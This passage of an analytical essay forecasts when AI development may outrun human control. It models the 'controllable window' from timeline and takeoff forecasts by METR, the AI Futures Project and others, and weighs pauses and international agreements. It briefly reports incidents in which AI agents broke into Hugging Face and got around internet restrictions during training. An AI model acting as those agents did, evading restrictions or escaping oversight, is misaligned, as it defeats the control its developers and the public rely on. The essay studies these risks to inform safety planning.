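METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before had a much larger effect on forecasts than any of these. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They also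 saw no sign of a major bottleneck ahead, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the forecasters', the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%.

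All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median had been around 2030. In their model, the automated coder comes before this milestone, so the new forecast implies an automated coder in 2027 at the latest, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's April median and three years earlier than Lifland's. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

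The forecasters used several methods, most of which give dates in 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the levels of automation that Anthropic published gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when limited to runs that match METR's estimate for November, and a later date when the runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May. These methods share much of their evidence, most of which comes from one company.

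That evidence is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were 1.3 or 3 times the historical one. Different choices in the analysis gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

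If overall progress were 1.4 times as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year. Progress would then be close to what a careful forecaster had already expected, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

Outsiders can't easily settle which reading is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported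 that he also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. To go from a useful assistant to a superhuman researcher within 14 months, AI would therefore have to improve at the part of the work where it is weakest.

The forecasters' dates have moved by years in both directions in 20 months, so their present agreement on 2027 shouldn't be given too much weight. In April 2025 their model predicted that a milestone close to the automated coder would be reached in 2027 or 2028. By December 2025 they had a better model, which predicted about 2032, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. A year later, they think AI is speeding up research much more than the better model predicted.

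The blogger thezvi thinks the group should have changed its mind months earlier, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Before METR's report, Redwood had raised its estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%.

METR's findings also suggest that the public will learn of a milestone late. The acceleration is clearest when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR thought the company's public August risk report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models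 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, thinks Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. If companies recognise their own thresholds only in hindsight, they could also recognise the ceiling only after reaching it.

### The case for later dates

Data from real work inside AI companies suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter research tasks than METR's benchmark implies. Between June and October 2026, the length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while most real work is messier.

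This objection applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic too, since the doubled rate was for well-specified tasks. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail, and progress there may be faster than at OpenAI or Google. Four months is also a short time to measure a trend. The objection is strongest against forecasts that rely on time horizons and weaker against those that rely on measured speed-ups, which already include the messy parts of the job.

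Kwa built a forecasting model that avoids time horizons altogether, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It calculates *f*, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, from effective computing power *E*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware:

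*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*E*/*E*½)^*v*.

Here *E*½ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly automation rises with capability. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so the same amount of human labour supports 1/(1 − *f*) times as much work, where *f* is the fraction of tasks automated. That is twice as much at half automation and a hundred times as much at 99%.

With a middling value of *v*, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 490,000 times as much effective computing power. Kwa assumed that hardware was growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year, so effective computing power was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase takes about five years. In the full model, research also speeds up as AI does more of it, and slows down as improvements get harder to find and hardware grows less quickly. The model's median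 date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never automates everything, its progress doesn't accelerate on its own, and people can't work around the tasks it can't do. He calls the parameter values educated guesses, and spent only about 15 hours on the project. The most useful result seems to be that the forecast changes little when those values change. He got a date after 2036 only when he assumed both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

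Some large surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. Skilled general forecasters gave 2047. But the panel used a demanding definition, which requires the AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

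In July 2026, the median forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but companies have reasons to set ambitious targets.

| Source and date | Year given | What should exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | AI that makes all human AI researchers unnecessary |
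| OpenAI's target | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | AI that replaces a leading company's coding staff |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | The same |
| METR, February 2026 | 2032 | AI that can do over 99% of AI research and development |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 and October 2032 | A weakly general AI, and the first general one |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2050 | AI better than strong professionals at all non-physical work |

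Much of the range comes from the definitions. An AI could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be worse than a good lawyer, so the first and last rows could both be right. The wording of a question can also move the median forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, the median was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for automating every occupation, although the first seems to imply that the second is at least possible.

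The rows about AI research are more relevant to control, because AI research uses skills similar to those needed for hacking and research sabotage. The expert survey would matter for the ceiling mainly if persuasion or a broad understanding of people turned out to be the skill that defeats control.

### From a milestone to the ceiling

Suppose control fails some fixed time after the automated coder arrives. The table uses hypothetical gaps between the two events because nobody has estimated them. The first two rows use the April medians, and the third puts the automated coder in mid-2027 to illustrate what the November forecasts imply.

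| Automated coder | Ceiling reached at once | 12 months later | 36 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Mid-2030 (Lifland) | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2033 |
| Mid-2027 (illustration) | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Replacing Kokotajlo's April median for the automated coder with Lifland's moves the date of the ceiling by two years, while replacing the shortest gap between the automated coder and the ceiling with the longest moves it by three. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's median and expects control to last three more years gets mid-2031, as does someone who accepts Lifland's and expects control to last one more year. Forecasters have spent years arguing about when the automated coder will arrive and hardly any time on the gap. Now that Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect rapid automation in 2027, the gap accounts for most of the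 remaining disagreement.

If automating research were itself enough to defeat control, because of how much work AI agents do and how much access they get, there would be no gap between the arrival of an automated coder and the ceiling. A longer gap fits Greenblatt's guess that control breaks down with systems slightly smarter than any human, since an automated coder could be well short of that. The length of the gap in months depends on takeoff speed. It could also shrink if the automated coder arrives sooner, because the same speed-up would bring its successors forward.

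Starting from a later milestone requires less guesswork. The November forecasts give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to what Greenblatt calls scientist-level AI, one step below the level at which he expects control to be breaking down. If that step took less than a year, the same forecasts would imply at least a 35–65% chance that frontier AI passes the ceiling before 2029. Redwood's estimate from before METR's report suggests a much lower chance, since it gave less than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate even AI research by then.

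All of these dates could be later if companies slow down AI development, but the AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that they won't. If companies used the extra time to improve their safeguards, they would delay the dates further, because better safeguards would raise the ceiling.

A median is also the wrong date for a company to plan around, because if the median is right, a company whose safeguards are ready by then has an even chance of being too late. In December 2025, when Lifland's median was in 2032, he gave a 10% chance of mid-2027 or earlier and a 10% chance of 2085 or later. A company that accepted a 10% chance of being late would have had to aim to have its safeguards ready by mid-2027, five years before the median. By November 2026, the evidence had led him to move his central forecast for an even more advanced milestone to 2027.

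## How does takeoff speed set the length of the controllable window?

The controllable window is the period between AI becoming useful for safety research (the usefulness floor) and becoming uncontrollable (the control ceiling). Its length depends on how far apart these two capability levels are and how quickly AI gets from one to the other. If AI reaches the floor in 2027 and the ceiling in 2030, people have three years to use it. If it reaches both in 2030, they have almost no time. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will pass the ceiling and still disagree about how useful it will have been by then.

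### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. It counts capability in doublings, for example of the time horizon. Let D be the number of doublings from the floor to the ceiling, g the number of doublings a year at the frontier, and c the number of doublings a year by which the ceiling rises as control improves. Then

window in years = D / (g − c).

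Suppose D is 7, a 128-fold increase, which is about the difference between tasks that take a skilled person two days and tasks that take a working year. If the frontier doubles every four months and the ceiling stays fixed, the window lasts 7/3 years, or 28 months. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Window |
|---|---|
| One doubling every four months, fixed ceiling | 28 months |
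| One doubling every seven months | 49 months |
| Progress five times as fast | 5.6 months |
| Each doubling takes 15% less time than the last | 18 months |
| Ceiling rises by one doubling a year | 42 months |
| Ceiling falls by one doubling a year | 21 months |

If the ceiling on controllable capability rises at least as fast as AI capability grows (c ≥ g), the window never closes. A company that could always trust last year's best model as a monitor would be roughly in this position, because its monitors would improve as fast as the models they watch. The ceiling could also fall, for example if automation gave AI agents more access or produced more work than people could check.

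The seven-month row is close to the pace before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* discusses why progress might return to that pace. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 came from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), companies could probably not continue that scaling for much more than another year. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which makes a return to the old pace look less likely.

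There is some evidence that each doubling of AI time horizons takes less time than the one before. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in 2026 that this already seems to be happening on software tasks that are easy to check. An AI that can notice and repair its own mistakes can keep working for longer and longer, which makes each doubling easier than the last.

In that case, the distance to the ceiling matters much less than it would at a steady pace. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time, even an infinite number of doublings takes less than 27 months. Moving the ceiling from seven doublings away to fourteen would lengthen the window by only six months, compared with the 28 months it would add at a steady pace.

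Faster progress also reduces the time that better safeguards add. At the ordinary pace, a ceiling that rises by one doubling a year adds 14 months to the window, for a total of 42 months. With progress five times as fast, the same improvement adds less than two weeks. Even if AI made control research five times as fast too, the window would be only 8.4 months.

### Large jumps and slow tests

The formula treats progress as smooth, but companies get a new model every few months, and each one is a jump in capability. The size of the jump depends on how fast the field is progressing and how long the company takes to produce a model.

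Suppose a company produces a new model every four months. At the ordinary pace, each model is one doubling better than the last, so seven models fall within the 28-month window. If the company tests each model for three months before using it for important work, it loses three of those 28 months.

If progress is five times as fast and the company still needs four months per model, each model is five doublings better than the last. Only one or two models can fall within a window of seven doublings. In three cases out of five there is only one, and the company has it for four months before the next model exceeds the ceiling. If testing takes three months, the company can use the model for one month. It could keep using the previous model during the tests, but that model would be below the usefulness floor.

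With a six-month cycle, each jump would be seven and a half doublings, so the frontier could skip the window without anyone ever having a model that was both useful enough and controllable.

Jumps in capability are also hard to predict. Greenblatt found Claude Opus 4.5 significantly better than he had expected, revised his expectations, and then found Opus 4.6 better than expected again. A company has to decide to train a model before it can test that model, so it can't be sure the next jump will end below the ceiling. It can protect itself by stopping while it is still one large jump below the ceiling, but then it gives up the most useful models it could have controlled.

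Smaller steps in capability would help. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay setting out the case for OpenAI's strategy, argues that a sudden jump could take AI beyond the safety measures of the time. It also predicts that developers will use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, which works better if the two are similar. Some steps are already small. Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or less than a month's progress on Epoch's trend.

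### What happens after AI automates coding

The AI Futures Project's model divides the automation of AI research into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder. In the second, AI acquires research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with an AI researcher good enough to make human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence or a lack of computing power stalls progress.

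Superintelligence arrives in the third stage. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, where "much better" means that the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The controllable window probably covers most of the second stage. AI that has automated coding should be able to speed up safety research considerably. Greenblatt expects control to break down around when AI becomes slightly smarter than any human, which would be early in the third stage. The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

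The evidence about AI's research taste is mixed. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. He guessed that, at the current rate, AI was at least several years away from matching the research taste of the top human experts. In Anthropic's own comparisons from April, though, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. In August the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

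Those results don't refute Greenblatt, who thinks AI's judgement is worst where answers are hard to check. But if AI's taste is already close to expert level when it automates coding, the second stage will be short. People who want to use controlled AI for safety research would then lose much of the period when it could be most useful.

### What makes takeoff fast

AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop, but progress accelerates only under certain conditions, which Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* sets out. In the AI Futures Model, the outcome of the third stage depends mainly on whether AI's skill at choosing experiments improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last.

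The group describes the race with a ratio *b*, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before:

*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Here *r* measures how well research ability keeps up with the difficulty of finding new ideas. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario used values of 1.56 and 2.77, which make each doubling take 78% or 64% as long as the last. The central settings of December 2025 correspond to an *r* of about 0.8, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if improvements in taste alone drove progress.

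That result is very uncertain. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the group's simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in the earlier forecast. Progress in the full model is also faster than the ratio alone suggests, because computing power keeps growing and better coding helps a little. Better coding helps less over time, since a company with a vast number of AI programmers still has to wait for computers to run its experiments.

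In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. His model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips and on the wider economy. He also thought companies with plenty of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer expensive experiments.

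If the controllable window opens at the automated coder and closes somewhere below superintelligence, it must be shorter than the interval between those two milestones. Lifland's odds then implied at least a 30% chance that it would last less than a year. The window could be longer than that interval only if AI became useful enough before it automated coding. This is possible, because a modest speed-up of the most important safety research might be worth having.

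A single guess can change the interval a lot. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's settings gave one year from the automated coder to superintelligence. Replacing only his estimate of how quickly research taste improves (3.0) with Lifland's (2.1) lengthened the interval to 1.75 years, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. Lifland later raised his estimate to 2.3 because of P-Zero's work.

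The August version of the model also assigns a lower probability to very fast takeoffs, because it simulates the training runs that companies need before they can benefit from better algorithms. That delay lengthens the controllable window on average. But if improvements accumulate while one AI model is training, the next one gets them all at once, so the delay also makes the jumps in capability between models larger.

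In the model, early automation of coding tends to come with fast takeoff, which makes a short window more likely. Among the December 2025 simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than in the *AI 2027* forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because a later takeoff would start with far more computing power, which might make it extremely fast. He also trusts the model less about takeoff than about dates.

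### Davidson's estimates

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, made a slower forecast in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The essay describes this takeoff as gradual and continuous, but terrifying.

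In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered a faster route that needs no extra chips. They concluded from the historical effect of research on algorithms that AI could improve its own software fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the research. They also found possible ways around two obstacles, the months that companies need to train a model and the cost of experiments.

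*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, one in software and two involving hardware. The hardware loops are slower because people have to build factories. If the software loop stalls, the hardware loops could still bring superintelligence within a few years, which is why Lifland raised his three-year odds much more than his one-year odds.

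| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs | Significantly superhuman AI | About four years |
| *AI 2027* scenario, 2025 | Automated coding | Superintelligence | About one year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under one year, 60% under three |
| Kokotajlo's settings, spring 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | One year |
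| The same with Lifland's estimate for taste | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1.75 years |

Davidson's four-year forecast is less of an outlier than it looks, because it starts much earlier, when AI can do a fifth of all jobs. If AI at that level were already useful for safety research, his forecast would be a better guide to the length of the controllable window than the later forecasts.

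Greenblatt used to think that AI would improve a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. By the spring he expected it to improve a fair amount faster, partly because he foresaw companies using much more computing power for training. At the same time, he nearly doubled his estimate of the chance of full research automation by the end of 2028.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies added no researchers and no chips. They trace the effect of an improvement through a loop. A more capable model contributes more research, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and better algorithms make the next model more capable. The loop sustains itself if

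return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled each year, so they set the return to 1. They set the last factor to 6.5 because a model gains that many ECI points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The middle factor therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

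Suppose a new model scores one point higher and raises research effort by 15%. Algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or roughly one more point. That point leads to another in the same way, and so on. If a one-point gain raises research effort by less than 15%, each round adds less than the one before, and the gains shrink toward zero.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become around ten times as productive.

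The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be only about 4% per point. Greenblatt seems to agree, because he writes in the title of an essay on the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the fourfold figure were true.

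The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it improves tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort has still only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to around 7% per point. That would put it below the 9% estimate but above the 4% estimate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

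So the finding that feedback doesn't yet sustain itself is plausible but fragile. It may also stop being true, since Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point on research is growing.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the same question in terms of a reproduction number. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one other, and AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Shorter cycles make this amplification faster. The number can pass 1 at any level of capability, and before anyone sees progress speed up, so a company that watched only its models' scores might not learn that the window was shrinking until much of it had gone.

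### Fast progress without runaway feedback

The window can close quickly even if the loop never sustains itself. At 9% per point, each point gained leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of a point more, and so on, until the original point has become about 2.4 points. This feedback can make progress much faster for as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips, and the length of the window depends on the speed of progress, whatever its cause.

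A short burst of faster progress could also be enough to cross the window. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. If the software that runs a chip's basic operations is 50% efficient, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress then slows until AI learns to improve something else. If a spurt made progress five times as fast for six months, it would cover seven and a half doublings, more than the whole window in the example, even though an economist could reasonably say afterwards that it had fizzled out.

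Acceleration might be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think it is most likely in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, with slower progress in messier fields. This could be the worst pattern for control, because it is easy to check whether a hack worked but hard to check much of alignment research. AI could then become more dangerous much faster than it became more useful for safety, shrinking D as well as raising g.

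Limits on computing power could lengthen the window. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons, which would lengthen the 28-month window to 56 months. Growth in computing power might slow without anyone planning it. Local opposition in the United States led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, in which case automated research would have to wait for more chips.

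### What the pauses of 2026 bought

Companies can also slow down on purpose, and two leading ones did in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

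OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Less than eight weeks later, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

These pauses are evidence that a company may stop voluntarily even in a race. But both companies stopped after something had gone wrong, and neither stopped for long. Anthropic's pause fell within a period when METR estimates its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

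If every frontier company paused development for two weeks, the window would be two weeks longer. Two weeks is less than 2% of a 28-month window but about 8% of a 5.6-month one, so pauses matter more when progress is fast. Their value also depends on what developers do during them. If developers used a two-month pause to raise the ceiling by half a doubling, the window would grow by another two months at the ordinary pace of progress.

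What a company pauses also matters. If it stops training stronger models but keeps using the ones it can control, it gains time in which AI can work on safety. OpenAI's September pause applied to tool use as well as training, so its best models could do little safety research, and the work was left mostly to people and older AI. That was sensible if OpenAI doubted that it could control its best models.

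### When to slow down

A pause before AI reaches the usefulness floor delays the window without making it longer. The pause might shorten the window, because companies could keep buying chips and then use them all at once. Suppose half of the three doublings a year comes from growth in computing power, and this growth continues during a one-year ban on large training runs. The first model after the ban could be one and a half doublings better from the extra hardware alone. If that jump happened inside the window, it would shorten the window by six months.

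*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly argues for moving quickly now, because a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers can learn more about safety when they have powerful systems to study, and governments usually act only after they have seen what a technology can do. In the discussion of the essay, one commenter guessed that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later. The pause would then be a mistake only if the later months were more than twice as valuable, and another commenter thought they were ten times as valuable for alignment research.

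This reasoning assumes that companies will use the later months well and that rushing now slows progress later. A critic of the essay objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't choose a slow one. The case for early speed also looks weaker than it did in 2023, because AI that researchers can usefully study already exists and a pause now might fall inside the window.

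### If rivals continue

The controllable window depends on the most capable models from any company, so a pause by one company lengthens it only until a rival catches up. Five days after the press reported OpenAI's September pause, 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) described a new competing model. Anthropic's policy reflects the same problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

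A lead over competitors lengthens the controllable window by a larger proportion when takeoff is fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. If the American companies all stopped just below the ceiling, they would have up to seven months before a Chinese company passed it. The full seven months would lengthen a 28-month window by a quarter and more than double a 5.6-month one.

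However, they would have to agree to stop together and keep the lead. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals the leading company's model, so the company can slow down for only a few months. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Lifland said his group had tried to write a good ending in which people had more time to solve alignment, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. In the good ending they published, the company's methods turn out to work, but it never has time to confirm this.

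AI Futures Project has since proposed an agreement between governments that would provide much more time. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo describes the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing.

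The plan would pause AI at about the level of top human experts. If Greenblatt is right about where control breaks down, that level is just below the ceiling for control, so for years people could use AI that was nearly as useful as controlled AI can be. In the formula, governments would cut g to almost zero after most of D was used up. This leaves little room for error about where the ceiling is. A country that overestimated it by a doubling or two would spend the pause relying on AI it couldn't control.

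According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, checking compliance with the plan is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, and a secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. Kokotajlo's group gives this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens.
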